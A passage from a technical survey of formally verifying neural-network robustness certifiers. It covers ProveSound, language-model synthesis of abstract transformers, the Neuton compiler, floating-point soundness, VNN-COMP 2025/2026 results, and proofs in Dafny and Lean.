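|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly affine | 1,773 | 455 | 890 | 10 |
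| DeepPoly MaxPool | 370 | 81 | 197 | 1,396 |
| DeepZ affine | 899 | 12 | 855 | 833 |
| DeepZ MaxPool | 444 | 407 | 365 | 1,781 |
| RefineZono affine | 353 | 4 | 330 | 153 |
| RefineZono MaxPool | 400 | 361 | 376 | 1,452 |
| IBP affine | 591 | 34 | 541 | 184 |

In the 2025 figures, finding a fault in a composite operation took at least as long as the proof in 10 of 20 cases, although Singh and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it always takes less time because one counterexample is enough. For DeepPoly's MaxPool, Z3 took seven times as long to find the fault as to prove the correct version. One plausible reason is that, for a counterexample, Z3 must choose values and bounds for ten inputs that satisfy every assumption at once, while a proof may need only a few of the assumptions.

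The random choice of fault also matters, since the time for DeepPoly's affine rule fell from 455 seconds to 10 and the time for its MaxPool rule rose from 81 to 1,396. Singh and colleagues don't state how many faults they used for each figure. If a MaxPool check is still running after ten minutes, a user can't tell whether the transformer is wrong or Z3 is just slow.

Every published certifier rule specified and checked with ProveSound passed, which agrees with the earlier proofs by hand. The evidence that ProveSound catches errors therefore comes entirely from the damaged specifications. The soundness theorem guarantees that ProveSound can't prove a transformer sound if it is unsound on some network within the width bounds. The tests show that the Python implementation works on these examples and that Z3 reaches an answer, though sometimes only after half an hour.

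Random swaps resemble typing errors, not mistaken beliefs about a function, such as the assumption that GELU always increases. They also don't cover faults that appear only above the chosen width, or faults in the libraries people use.

Some swaps also preserve soundness. In the ReLU case where the input is never negative, the correct rule sets L and U to prev. Changing prev to curr gives curr ≤ curr ≤ curr, which is always true. ProveSound would be right to accept this rule, although its linear bounds are useless.

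### Letting language models write the transformers

Since ProveSound can reject a bad transformer in seconds, the author of a transformer doesn't have to be reliable. Gu and colleagues took advantage of this in November 2025 and had language models write the code. Their program works in rounds:

1. It gives a model a prompt that describes the operation, the abstract shape and the grammar of ConstraintFlow, together with two worked examples. The model returns several candidates.
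2. A parser checks each candidate for errors such as unmatched brackets, undefined names and mismatched types. If it finds one, a separate model gets the error message and tries to repair the code. The program discards candidates that still fail after a set number of attempts.
3. ProveSound checks the remaining candidates. If one is sound, the program returns it and stops.
4. Otherwise, the program gives each unsound candidate a score, called its cost. The candidate with the lowest cost goes into the next prompt, along with its counterexamples.

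A candidate with one wrong sign and a candidate that is wrong everywhere are both judged "unsound", so the program needs the cost function to tell which is the better starting point.

Gu and colleagues explain the calculation with HardSigmoid, which rises from 0 at −3 to 1 at 3. The difficult case is an input range from l < −3 to u > 3, where the graph bends twice. A candidate from Llama4-Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, used the line (x − l)/(u − l) as both the lower and the upper bound. For l = −4 and u = 4, this line is x/8 + 0.5. It fails as a lower bound at x = −3, where it is 0.125 and HardSigmoid is 0, and as an upper bound at x = 3, where it is 0.875 and HardSigmoid is 1.

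To compute the cost, the program samples some inputs, here the nine whole numbers from −4 to 4. At each one it measures how far the true output lies outside the bounds:

| x | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 0 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0 |

It then multiplies each violation by a weight meant to emphasise places where the function is steep. The weight is ln(1 + e^s) divided by the sum of these values over all samples, where s is the size of the slope. At x = 3, the weight is about 0.114 and the violation is 0.125, which gives the largest product, 0.0142. Z3 also returned counterexamples with ranges from −5 to 4 and from −5 to 5, which score 0.0230 and 0.0190. The candidate's cost is the highest of these scores, 0.0230.

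This cost function is an imperfect measure of how wrong a transformer is. Its weights hardly depend on the slope, since the value for the sloping part of HardSigmoid is only about an eighth higher than for the flat parts. They depend much more on the number of samples, because they always add up to 1. If the range were −30 to 30, again with one sample per whole number, the same candidate would be wrong by up to 0.45 but would score only 0.008. An unsound candidate can score zero if all its violations fall between the samples. A misleading score can send the search in a poor direction, but it can't let an unsound transformer through, because ProveSound decides whether each transformer is sound.

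Another candidate printed in the paper gets the difficult case right by using different lines, L = (x + 3)/(u + 3) and U = (x − l)/(3 − l). It fails when l < −3 and u ≤ 3, where the upper bound contains a stray factor of l. Z3 refuted it with l = −4, u = 2 and an input of 1.5. The true output is 0.75, but the candidate's upper bound is −5/18.

### The convergence theorem

Gu and colleagues prove that if every refinement lowers the cost by more than a fixed amount λ, their search reaches a cost of zero, and so a sound transformer, after at most (starting cost)/λ steps, rounded up. This follows because the cost after t steps is below the starting cost minus t·λ, and a cost can't be negative. In the experiments λ was 0.0001, so a starting cost of 0.0230 gives at most 230 steps.

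This argument shows that the improvements must stop within 230 steps. They stop if the program finds a sound transformer, but they also stop if the model fails to produce a better answer. The theorem rules out the second case only by assuming that every step improves, so it leaves open whether a language model will keep improving its answers.

The assumption also fails when the cost is close to zero. From a cost of 0.00008, a drop of more than 0.0001 would make the cost negative, so not even a sound candidate would satisfy the rule. This does no harm in practice, because the program accepts a sound candidate without comparing costs. If it finds none within a fixed number of rounds, it stops and returns the best unsound one. How often the search succeeds therefore has to be measured by experiment.

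### How the models did

Gu and colleagues tested how well four language models could write an abstract transformer for HardSigmoid with DeepPoly's shape. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced a sound transformer without needing any counterexamples. The older GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, produced one after several rounds with some feedback. Llama4-Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 needed many more repairs and counterexamples.

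GPT-5 needed feedback for ELU, sigmoid and GELU, and it needed more for the more complicated functions. Gu and colleagues worked out the counterexamples for this feedback by hand. All four models are now more than a year old, and the gap between GPT-5 and the others suggests that newer models would need the feedback loop mainly for difficult operations. The study gives no success rates because it ran each task several times and reports the best run.

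An ablation study with Llama4-Maverick removed parts of the system to see what they contributed. With the full system, the model reached sound transformers within a few rounds. Without the cost function, its code was usually valid but mostly unsound. Without the repair step as well, much of the code was invalid. Removing the cost function also left the model with only the repair messages, so it apparently lost the counterexamples too. The study therefore supports feeding back verification results, but it doesn't show whether the numerical cost adds anything to the counterexamples, which program-synthesis tools have used on their own for years.

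### Was HardSigmoid new?

Gu and colleagues write that they chose HardSigmoid because the literature contained no globally sound DeepPoly transformer for it, so a model could not simply recall one. But Singh and colleagues' April 2025 experiments include a DeepPoly transformer for HardSigmoid that ProveSound verified in 2.2 seconds, which seems to contradict this claim. Avaljot Singh and Gagandeep Singh co-wrote both papers.

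The April paper doesn't print the HardSigmoid rule, but it states that the specifications from the experiments are in its software artifact, *ProveSound*, which has been public since January 2025. The artifact may or may not have been in a model's training data, but HardSigmoid is simple enough that a model could probably write the rule without having been trained on it.

Gu and colleagues also list no handwritten transformer for ReLU6 or HardSwish, although the April paper reports verified ones for both and prints the code for HardSwish. Their DeepPoly prompt gives the model part of the answer, because it includes helper functions from that code, among them the formula for the slope of the line between two points on the HardSwish curve.

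### Precision of the generated transformers

Gu and colleagues measured how precise GPT-5's transformers are by running them on image classifiers and counting how many correctly classified images the certifier could prove robust. Every pixel could change by up to 0.005 on MNIST, and a single pixel by up to 0.8 on CIFAR-10.

Gu and colleagues compared GPT-5's transformers for ReLU and HardTanh with ones that experts had written by hand. In all 30 comparisons that used DeepPoly's shape, the two versions certified the same fraction of images to four decimal places. The researchers explain that GPT-5 had written the same rules in a different form.

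The other operations have no such baseline, and the results vary widely:

| Operation | Network | Images certified |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU6 | MNIST, 3 layers of 100 neurons | 73% |
| HardSigmoid | MNIST, 3 layers of 100 neurons | 23% |
| HardSigmoid | MNIST, 9 layers of 100 neurons | 100% |
| HardSwish | CIFAR-10, 4 layers of 100 neurons | 12% |
| ELU | MNIST, 3 layers of 100 neurons | 14% |

HardSigmoid does much better on nine layers than on three, which is odd because bounds normally get looser with depth. The deep network's output may barely change with its input. A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust, so the few images it gets right would all count as certified. Gu and colleagues don't report the networks' accuracy, which would show whether this is the explanation.

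The evaluation reportedly used the full test set, but the MNIST figures look like fractions of about 100 images (0.2323, for instance, is 23/99), so differences of a few points mean little. The summary table also gives 100% for a six-layer HardSigmoid network on MNIST, while the full table gives 29% for a network with the same description.

The search doesn't reward precision, because every sound transformer has a cost of zero and the program stops at the first one it finds. For example, when the input can have either sign, GPT-5's rule for sigmoid uses the constants 0 and 1 as its linear bounds, which hold for any input. Amurth, an earlier synthesis tool that doesn't use language models, looks for the most precise sound transformer that its language can express, although its search may never finish. The cost-based search could also aim for precision by continuing after the first sound candidate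 and giving a lower cost to those with less space between L and U.

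## From a proved specification to running code

A ProveSound proof applies to a ConstraintFlow specification, which describes one neuron at a time and computes with real numbers. The program that certifies an actual network handles whole layers at once and rounds nearly every number it computes. The proof supports the program's bounds only to the extent that the program matches the specification. The deployed network also rounds, so its outputs can differ from the exact outputs the proof covers.

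### One multiplication, two results

Running a specification neuron by neuron would be far too slow for layers with thousands of neurons. Practical certifiers therefore store numbers in tensors and use a library such as PyTorch for the arithmetic. Someone has to translate the rule for one neuron into tensor operations, and it is easy to make a mistake without noticing.

In the seven-neuron example, one layer computes x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2, with both inputs between −1 and 1. If a later neuron computes x3 + 3·x4, substituting for x3 and x4 gives 4·x1 − 2·x2, which reaches its maximum of 6 at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1.

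A tensor program stores the coefficients of x3 + 3·x4 as the vector (1, 3). It stores the bounds of x3 and x4 as a matrix with the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). To backsubstitute, it multiplies the vector and the matrix element by element and then adds up the rows. The vector has one axis and the matrix has two, so the program can line them up in two ways:

| Each coefficient multiplies | Rows after multiplying | Sum of the rows | Upper bound |
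|---|---|---|---|
| one row | (1, 1) and (3, −3) | 4·x1 − 2·x2 | 6 |
| one column | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | 2·x1 | 2 |

Both versions run without an error. By default, PyTorch and the similar library NumPy multiply by columns, because they match up the last axes. A certifier that relied on this default would report that the neuron never exceeds 2.

In general, the program multiplies a tensor of shape [n] by one of shape [n, n], where n is the number of neurons in the network. The matrix is always square because a bound on any neuron may include any other neuron, so aligning the vector with the wrong axis doesn't produce the length mismatch that would normally stop the program. Singh and colleagues point out that no default alignment can be right everywhere, because the correct choice depends on what each axis represents.

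For a layer of m neurons, the coefficients have shape [m, n], while the bounds still have shape [n, n]. The program must copy the coefficients along a new last axis and the bounds along a new first axis, multiply the two [m, n, n] tensors, and sum over the middle axis. Certifying a batch of images together adds another axis to only some of the tensors. The specification just uses `map` and contains none of these steps.

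### How Neuton finds the missing steps

Neuton, Singh and colleagues' compiler for ConstraintFlow, derives the tensor operations from the specification. For each intermediate result, it records the stored shape and a broadcast factor for each axis, which is the number of times the program may have to repeat the data along that axis. For example, if all m neurons in a layer share a list of n neurons, the list has shape [1, n] and factors [m, 1]. The weights differ for each of the m neurons, so they have shape [m, n] and factors [1, 1]. When the program combines the two, the position of m in the list's factors shows which axis to copy the list along.

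A `map` adds an axis for the terms of the expression and sums over that axis at the end. The function inside it may add its own axes or contain another `map`. Neuton therefore keeps its records on a stack. It pushes a new record when it enters a `map` and pops it when it leaves, so the top record always identifies the axis to sum over.

Carrying out these steps literally would take a lot of memory. With 500 neurons in the layer and 3,000 in the network, each [m, n, n] tensor has 4.5 billion entries. But copying, multiplying and summing in this pattern is equivalent to a matrix multiplication, so Neuton replaces the steps with a single matrix multiplication. Because most coefficients are zero, it also stores tensors in a sparse format, using blocks that match the network's layers. In the experiments, the programs took on average 26 times as long without such replacements and 11 times as long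 without the sparse format.

An optimisation can itself introduce an error. Neuton sometimes replaces "a if the condition holds, otherwise b" with

condition·a + (1 − condition)·b,

where the condition is 1 or 0. This version computes both branches. In DeepPoly's ReLU rule one branch divides by u − l, and when l = u that is a division by zero even if the rule ends up using a different branch. Multiplying the result by 0 doesn't repair it. Neuton therefore leaves conditionals that contain a division as they are.

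### What the translation proof covers

Singh and colleagues prove that running the generated program once on a layer gives each neuron the same value as ConstraintFlow's operational semantics. The main proof uses induction on the structure of expressions, and further theorems cover the optimisations, the sparse format and the generated Python code. If ProveSound has proved a specification sound, the tensor operations are also sound, under some conditions.

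One condition is that the function inside a `map` must return zero when the coefficient is zero. The specification applies the function only to the terms in an expression, whereas the compiled program applies it to a tensor with an entry for every neuron in the network. If the function returned n[l] whatever the coefficient, then for an expression with two terms in a network of 1,000 neurons, the specification would add two numbers and the compiled program would add 1,000. Singh and colleagues say that every use of `map` in network certification meets this condition.

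The theorems are also about real numbers, not floating-point numbers. For instance, the proof for conditionals relies on 0·b = 0, but in floating-point arithmetic 0·∞ is NaN ("not a number"), and certifiers use −∞ and +∞ as initial bounds. Replacing a sum with a matrix multiplication can change the order of the additions, which doesn't affect the result in real arithmetic but can change it when numbers are rounded.

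The theorem about generated code assumes that every library call computes the intended operation. For the sparse format, Singh and colleagues prove this about their algorithms, but they state that the Python and PyTorch code is not formally verified. They wrote all the proofs by hand and left out the details of cases they considered routine. So a mathematical argument supports the translation rules, but a programming mistake in Neuton could still produce a wrong certifier.

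### Certifiers that had never run

Neuton compiled eight certifiers from specifications of 11 to 67 lines. Singh and colleagues ran them on 32 MNIST and CIFAR-10 image classifiers, including fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, with a limit of 200 seconds per network.

Four of the certifiers (IBP, CROWN-IBP, DeepZ and DeepPoly) already had fast handwritten implementations. Neuton's version of DeepPoly was on average 13 times as fast as the ERAN library's on the networks that both completed, though ERAN handles only one image at a time. Neuton ran DeepPoly at 0.73 times the speed of the auto_LiRPA library on average. For CROWN-IBP, Neuton matched auto_LiRPA's speed on average but ran at 0.62 times its speed on the median network.

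Two designs had passed ProveSound's check in 2025 without ever running on a network:

- REUSE Cert, which reuses stored bounds, was faster than DeepPoly on 24 of the 32 networks. Its average precision was 53%, against 74% for DeepPoly.
- PolyZ, now called PolyZono, combines DeepPoly with a zonotope. It was exactly as precise as DeepPoly and slower on every network, so on these networks the zonotope contributed nothing.

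The other two designs are new. SkipPoly lets bounds refer to neurons two layers back, much like the modified ReLU transformer in the section on symbolic networks. It matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks and was at least as fast on 16. ZID uses DeepZ for the early layers, IBP for the middle ones and DeepPoly for the last. It was faster than DeepPoly on every network, and its average precision was 51%.

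Singh and colleagues also changed one line of the specification to vary how many layers DeepPoly's backsubstitution crosses. On some networks, stopping early didn't reduce precision and made the certifier up to 139 times faster. How early it could stop without losing precision varied between networks and wasn't predictable from the training method.

These experiments measure speed and precision but don't test soundness. A bug that makes bounds too narrow can look like an improvement, because the certifier then "proves" more.

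### What users still have to trust

Even with a proved specification and a compiler, a certificate depends on several components that could be faulty:

| Component | Possible fault |
|---|---|
| Input set, property and network file | They describe something other than what the user wanted to check |
| ProveSound | Its code builds the wrong formula, or its hand proof contains a mistake |
| Z3 | It returns "unsat" for a formula that has a solution |
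| Neuton | Its code departs from the translation rules in the proofs |
| Sparse-tensor library, PyTorch, Python | An operation returns the wrong tensor |
| Drivers and hardware | The arithmetic is wrong |

A wrong "sat" from Z3 does less damage than a wrong "unsat", because a developer can check a "sat" by putting the counterexample's numbers into the formula, while an "unsat" comes with no counterexample.

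Some of these faults would affect many certifiers at once, because all of them use the same compiler and library. But this also lets developers focus their testing on that shared code instead of checking a separate tensor program for every certifier.

### Rounding

Even if all these components work as intended, the numbers are still rounded. The common 32-bit format represents every whole number up to 16,777,216, but the next number it can represent is 16,777,218. The sum of 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 therefore depends on the order:

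- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, because the number in brackets rounds back to 16,777,216.
- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

A careful certifier allows for its own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. If it subtracts the large numbers first, it gets the interval [1, 1]. If it adds the 1 first, the intermediate result lies between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, and the final interval is [0, 2]. Both intervals contain the exact sum, 1. But a deployed network that adds the 1 first outputs 0, which is outside [1, 1].

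Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the exact output, and practically sound if it bounds every output the deployed network can produce. They prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it follows the deployed network's order of operations, precision and rounding. If that order is unknown, practical soundness is not guaranteed for interval arithmetic, or for DeepPoly and zonotope certifiers, which reduce to a form of interval arithmetic when they add fixed numbers.

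The order is hard to know in practice because it depends on the library, the processor and the batch size, and on parallel hardware it can change from one run to the next. A certifier could look for the order that gives the smallest result, but Szász and colleagues suspect that this problem is NP-hard. They also show that sorting the numbers by size doesn't always find that order.

Tests of ten verifier configurations, including DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefineZono and versions of β-CROWN, showed that none was practically sound. The test networks were designed to expose this problem, so the result doesn't show how often it matters for ordinary networks. A certificate with a wide margin is much less exposed to it than one with a very narrow margin.

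Their suggestion is to fix the order of operations in deployment and have the verifier follow it exactly. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error. Another option is to widen the bounds by the largest error that any order could cause. For a sum of n numbers in the 32-bit format, a standard estimate of that error is

(n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · (the sum of their absolute values).

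For the three numbers above, this estimate is about 4, and the interval from −3 to 5 contains both 0 and 1. But the estimate gets loose for long sums. For 2,048 numbers of absolute value 1, it is about 0.25, which could easily exceed the margin the certifier must prove.

ProveSound's theorem is about theoretical soundness because its symbolic network computes exactly. For instance, an affine neuron in that network equals its weighted sum, while a deployed neuron only approximates it.

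### Wrong answers in competition

The organisers of the annual verification competition generally don't know the right answers in advance. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes rules under which a tool that claims a violation has to supply an input that causes it. If the input is valid, tools that answered "holds" are wrong. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 150 points, which cancels 15 correct answers.

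Until 2026 the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints slightly, to allow for rounding, so contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, if the property says that an output stays below 1 and its true maximum is 0.99995, one tool could prove the property while another "refuted" it within the tolerance.

Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the input had to satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organisers computed the output themselves with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output missed the required value by at most 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but its answer could not be used against other tools. The organisers acknowledge that their reference output is also rounded, so cases very close to the boundary remain uncertain.

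Eight of the 13 tools had incorrect results in the regular track, which contained 3,373 instances:

| Tool | Correct "holds" | Correct "violated" | Incorrect, or no counterexample supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
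| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |

The last column counts both wrong answers and missing counterexamples, so it doesn't give the number of false proofs. Agate accounts for 955 of the 1,135 cases. Its developer partly blames the poor result on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, which made them invalid. That fits the table, where Agate has no correct "violated" answers.

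A low count of incorrect results is also weak evidence of soundness. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Yet the tool had only two incorrect results of any kind, and 204 of its "holds" answers counted as correct because a correct guess scores as much as a proof.

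The five tools with no incorrect results were Bright, NNV, n2v, PyRAT and Vibecheck. NNV and n2v include methods that give only probabilistic guarantees. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers said without qualification that it accounts for rounding. Their 2026 description makes this claim only for ordinary processors, not for graphics chips. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it placed second overall.

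### Benchmarks with known answers

A false "holds" is detected only if somebody finds a counterexample, so detection depends on which instances the competition includes. The team that proposed its vision-transformer benchmark removed most instances with known counterexamples and warns that the benchmark may not reveal soundness problems. In a CIFAR-100 benchmark, the same team kept about 18% of such instances to catch unsound tools.

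The 2026 version of SoundnessBench has 60 instances on two small networks. Its designers gave some of these instances counterexamples that are hard to find with standard search methods, so they know that "holds" is wrong for those instances even if every tool in the competition gives that answer. The benchmark comes from the team behind α,β-CROWN, one of the tools in the competition.

Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, encodes 100 random logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, as ReLU networks. Each network has a counterexample exactly when its formula has a solution, so the correct answer is known. The benchmark also tests for the opposite mistake, reporting a violation where none exists.

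Ladner and colleagues list using known answers as ground truth only as an idea for future competitions. Under the 2026 rule, a false "holds" on SoundnessBench could therefore escape a penalty if no tool found the hidden counterexample. They also hope to eventually require tools to supply proofs for their "holds" answers.

### Which faults a specification proof would catch

ProveSound could catch a wrong bound in an abstract transformer, such as the GELU rule that assumes the function always rises. It would not have caught Agate's bug, which affected counterexamples, not bounds. It also doesn't examine the code that reads the network file or the search that splits a problem into cases. If the search skipped a case, it could return a false proof even with sound bounds.

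Such a proof wouldn't help with SobolBox either, because its "holds" answers don't come from bounds that contain every output. The tool descriptions don't give the causes of NeuralSAT's or nnenum's errors, so it is unclear whether checking their transformers would have prevented any of those errors.

The column-by-column multiplication would also go unnoticed, because the specification is correct and the mistake is in the tensor code. Neuton's shape analysis is meant to prevent this mistake, and a simple test can detect it. ACT, one of the 2026 contestants, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values lie within the computed bounds. In the example, the input x1 = 1, x2 = −1 gives 6, above the reported maximum of 2.

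## Other ways to prove a claim about all networks

ProveSound's proofs hold only up to a chosen width, and they apply to a specification rather than the code that runs. Other researchers have proved claims about running code and about networks of any width by writing more of the proof themselves. Another group does not try to prove a claim about all networks and instead has the verifier produce a separate proof each time it runs.

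### A certifier proved in Dafny

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes assumptions and guarantees next to each piece of code, and the verifier tries to prove that the guarantees hold whenever the assumptions do. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) wrote a robustness certifier in Dafny and proved its code sound.

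Their certifier computes a Lipschitz bound L_ij for each pair of outputs i and j, instead of propagating bounds from neuron to neuron as DeepPoly does. If the input moves a straight-line distance d, the gap between the two outputs changes by at most L_ij·d. So if output j exceeds every other output i by more than e·L_ij, all inputs within distance e get the same label.

A matrix's operator norm is the most it can stretch any vector, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. The certifier therefore computes the bound L_ij by multiplying the operator norms of all layers except the last, then multiplying the result by the length of the difference between rows i and j of the last matrix.

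An example network uses the neurons x5 and x6 from the seven-neuron network and adds a last layer that outputs their values unchanged. The first layer turns (x1, x2) into (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), whose squared length is 2·(x1² + x2²), so the layer's norm is √2. The rows of the last matrix, (1, 0) and (0, 1), differ by (1, −1), which has length √2, so L is √2·√2 = 2. At the input (1, 1) the outputs are 2 and 0, and the certifier can certify any distance below 1. No method could do better, because some inputs just over 1 away, such as (1, −0.01), get the other label.

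The final check is a method called `Certify`. It receives an output vector v′, a distance e and a table L of Lipschitz bounds. The top-level theorem is its guarantee that, if it returns true, then

for every network N and every input v:
if N maps v to v′ and L contains valid Lipschitz bounds for N,
then every input within distance e of v gets the same label as v.

Dafny proves a formula that quantifies over networks, and `Certify` doesn't take the network as an argument. A separate method computes L from the network, with its own proof that the bounds are valid.

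### What the solver does and what people wrote

Dafny turns the code and its conditions into formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, normally Z3. As in ProveSound, an answer of "unsat" proves the claim.

Like `traverse`, the loop that multiplies the norms needs an invariant. The loop works backwards from the last layer, and its invariant is that the current product r is a Lipschitz bound for the layers processed so far. Once the loop has processed the first layer, r is a bound for the whole network.

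Z3 can't find these proofs unaided, because facts about vectors of unknown length usually need induction. Tobler and colleagues wrote three lemmas for this loop:

- The length of a vector is an upper bound on the operator norm of the matrix that has this vector as its only row.
- In a network with one layer, the norm of the difference between two rows is a Lipschitz bound for those two outputs.
- If r is a Lipschitz bound for the later layers, and s is at least the norm of the layer before them, then s·r is a Lipschitz bound for all of them together.

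Dafny verifies each lemma separately and then lets the solver use its conclusion. The lemmas hold for sequences of any length, so the theorem has no limit on width or depth. ProveSound writes out 2,048 inputs individually, while a formula in Dafny can refer to a whole matrix as one unknown.

Tobler and colleagues entered the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two facts about matrix norms into Dafny as axioms, which it accepts without proof. All three are textbook results, but a mistake in writing one down could let Dafny prove a false theorem.

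### Errors in the code it replaces

The design comes from an earlier, unverified certifier by Leino and colleagues. That certifier estimates the operator norm of a matrix M with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by MᵀM and measures how much M stretches the result. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a bound that is too small.

The Dafny version uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It replaces M with MᵀM n times, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes n further square roots. For the first layer in the example, n = 0, 1 and 2 give bounds of 2, 1.68 and 1.54, and the true norm is 1.41. Stopping early gives a looser bound that is still sound.

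Tobler and colleagues also found coding errors in the earlier program. To avoid dividing by zero, it added 0.000000001 to a vector's length before dividing by it, which makes the estimated norm too small when the weights are tiny. They exploited this by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer of an MNIST network and doubling those of the next. The old program then reported that the network was correct and robust on 98.42% of the 10,000 test images, at a distance of 1.58. For 8,682 of the images it had certified, they found a changed image within that distance that the network labelled differently. Another error made the program certify any output vector whose entries were all equal, whatever the distance. A proof about a specification would not have revealed either error.

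On networks trained to have small Lipschitz bounds, the verified code certifies almost as much as the unverified code:

| Dataset | Hidden neurons | Distance | Correct and certified | Same, unverified code | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.41% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 1,664 | 0.25 | 79.54% | 79.57% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 36.17% | 19 hours |

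Once the bounds exist, certifying an output takes about 8 milliseconds. The long times are partly due to exact fractions, which the certifier uses instead of floating-point numbers. (The theorem still treats the network itself as exact, so rounding in the deployed network remains uncovered.)

The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Biases would be easy to add, since subtracting two outputs of the same layer cancels them. The CIFAR-10 result is weak because the network labels only 57.7% of images correctly. With more advanced architectures, 78.1% of images are both labeled correctly and certified at the same distance, but with unverified code. Extending the proof to a different kind of certifier, such as DeepPoly, would require new lemmas, whereas a ProveSound user would only need to write a new specification.

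### TorchLean

In a proof assistant, people write proofs with some automation, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language, to define networks, run them and prove things about them.

TorchLean represents a network as a list of nodes, each with an operation and parents that must come earlier in the list. The proof that interval bounds are sound is an induction along this list, similar to the one behind ProveSound. For each operation, a lemma shows that a node's value lies in its computed interval if its parents' values lie in theirs. For a linear layer, the lemma uses the same sign rule as DeepPoly. The inequality holds for each term separately, so it holds for sums of any length, and the theorem needs no bound on width.

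Lean's kernel checks this induction, whereas Singh and colleagues proved theirs on paper. A second theorem connects the proof to the program that computes the intervals in TorchLean. Whenever the program returns an interval for a node and the evaluator returns a value, the value lies in the interval.

Both theorems are about intervals and cover a supported set of operations. For linear bounds like those in CROWN and DeepPoly, George and colleagues prove lemmas about individual operations. One lemma covers DeepPoly's ReLU bounds for any lower-line slope α between 0 and 1. In their summary, they describe the status of the interval and linear rules as "mixed", with proofs for a subset of the operations. TorchLean uses looser bounds for some of the others.

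### Imported certificates and floating point in TorchLean

Good linear bounds depend on choosing α well, and TorchLean leaves most of the search for good values to outside tools such as α,β-CROWN. The tool writes its bounds and α values for each node to a certificate file. Lean then recomputes every node's bounds from those of its parents and accepts the certificate only if the results match the bounds in the file. A bug in the outside search can't produce a false result, because Lean doesn't rely on how the tool found its numbers.

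On 30 MNIST properties, TorchLean's interval bounds proved none and its linear bounds proved six. An outside α-CROWN program reported 13, but each counts as a TorchLean result only after Lean has replayed its certificate. The six results also depend on ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's kernel can't check, and on a Python script that imported the networks.

For proofs about rounding, TorchLean can interpret the same network in several kinds of arithmetic. One uses exact real numbers, another computes each operation exactly and then rounds the result, and a third imitates 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit and can be run. George and colleagues prove that the last two agree for basic arithmetic as long as no result is infinite or undefined. They explicitly assume that a particular processor or graphics chip behaves the same way.

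The bit-by-bit version is very slow. In an experiment with a neural controller, one stage of the search took about 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds in Python.

### A proof for every run

The Dafny and Lean proofs cover programs designed with a proof in mind. The strongest verifiers are larger and change often. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have about 20,000 lines of code. The usual alternative to proving such a verifier correct is to have it write out a proof of each answer, which a much simpler program checks. People then need to verify only the checker, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*.

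A verifier can prove a violation by giving an input that causes it. Proving that no such input exists takes more work. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added such proofs to Marabou, a verifier that splits ReLUs into cases until the problem in each case is linear.

The seven-neuron example shows what a proof looks like. DeepPoly could not prove that x7 never exceeds 2.5. To prove it by cases, assume that x7 is at least 2.5 and derive a contradiction in each case:

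| Case | What the case adds | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| x3 ≤ 0 | x5 = 0 | x7 = x6, which is at most 2 |
| x3 ≥ 0, x4 ≤ 0 | x5 = x3, x6 = 0 | x7 = x5, which is at most 2 |
| x3 ≥ 0, x4 ≥ 0 | x5 = x3, x6 = x4 | x7 = 2·x1, which is at most 2 |

In the last case, the equations are x7 − x5 − x6 = 0, x5 − x3 = 0, x6 − x4 = 0, x3 − x1 − x2 = 0 and x4 − x1 + x2 = 0. Adding them gives x7 − 2·x1 = 0. But x7 is at least 2.5 and x1 is at most 1, so the left side is at least 0.5.

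Here each equation counts once, but in general the proof lists a multiplier for each equation. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a linear problem like this has no solution. The verifier finds the multipliers, and the checker only has to multiply, add, insert the bounds and check that the cases cover all possibilities.

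### Verifying the checker

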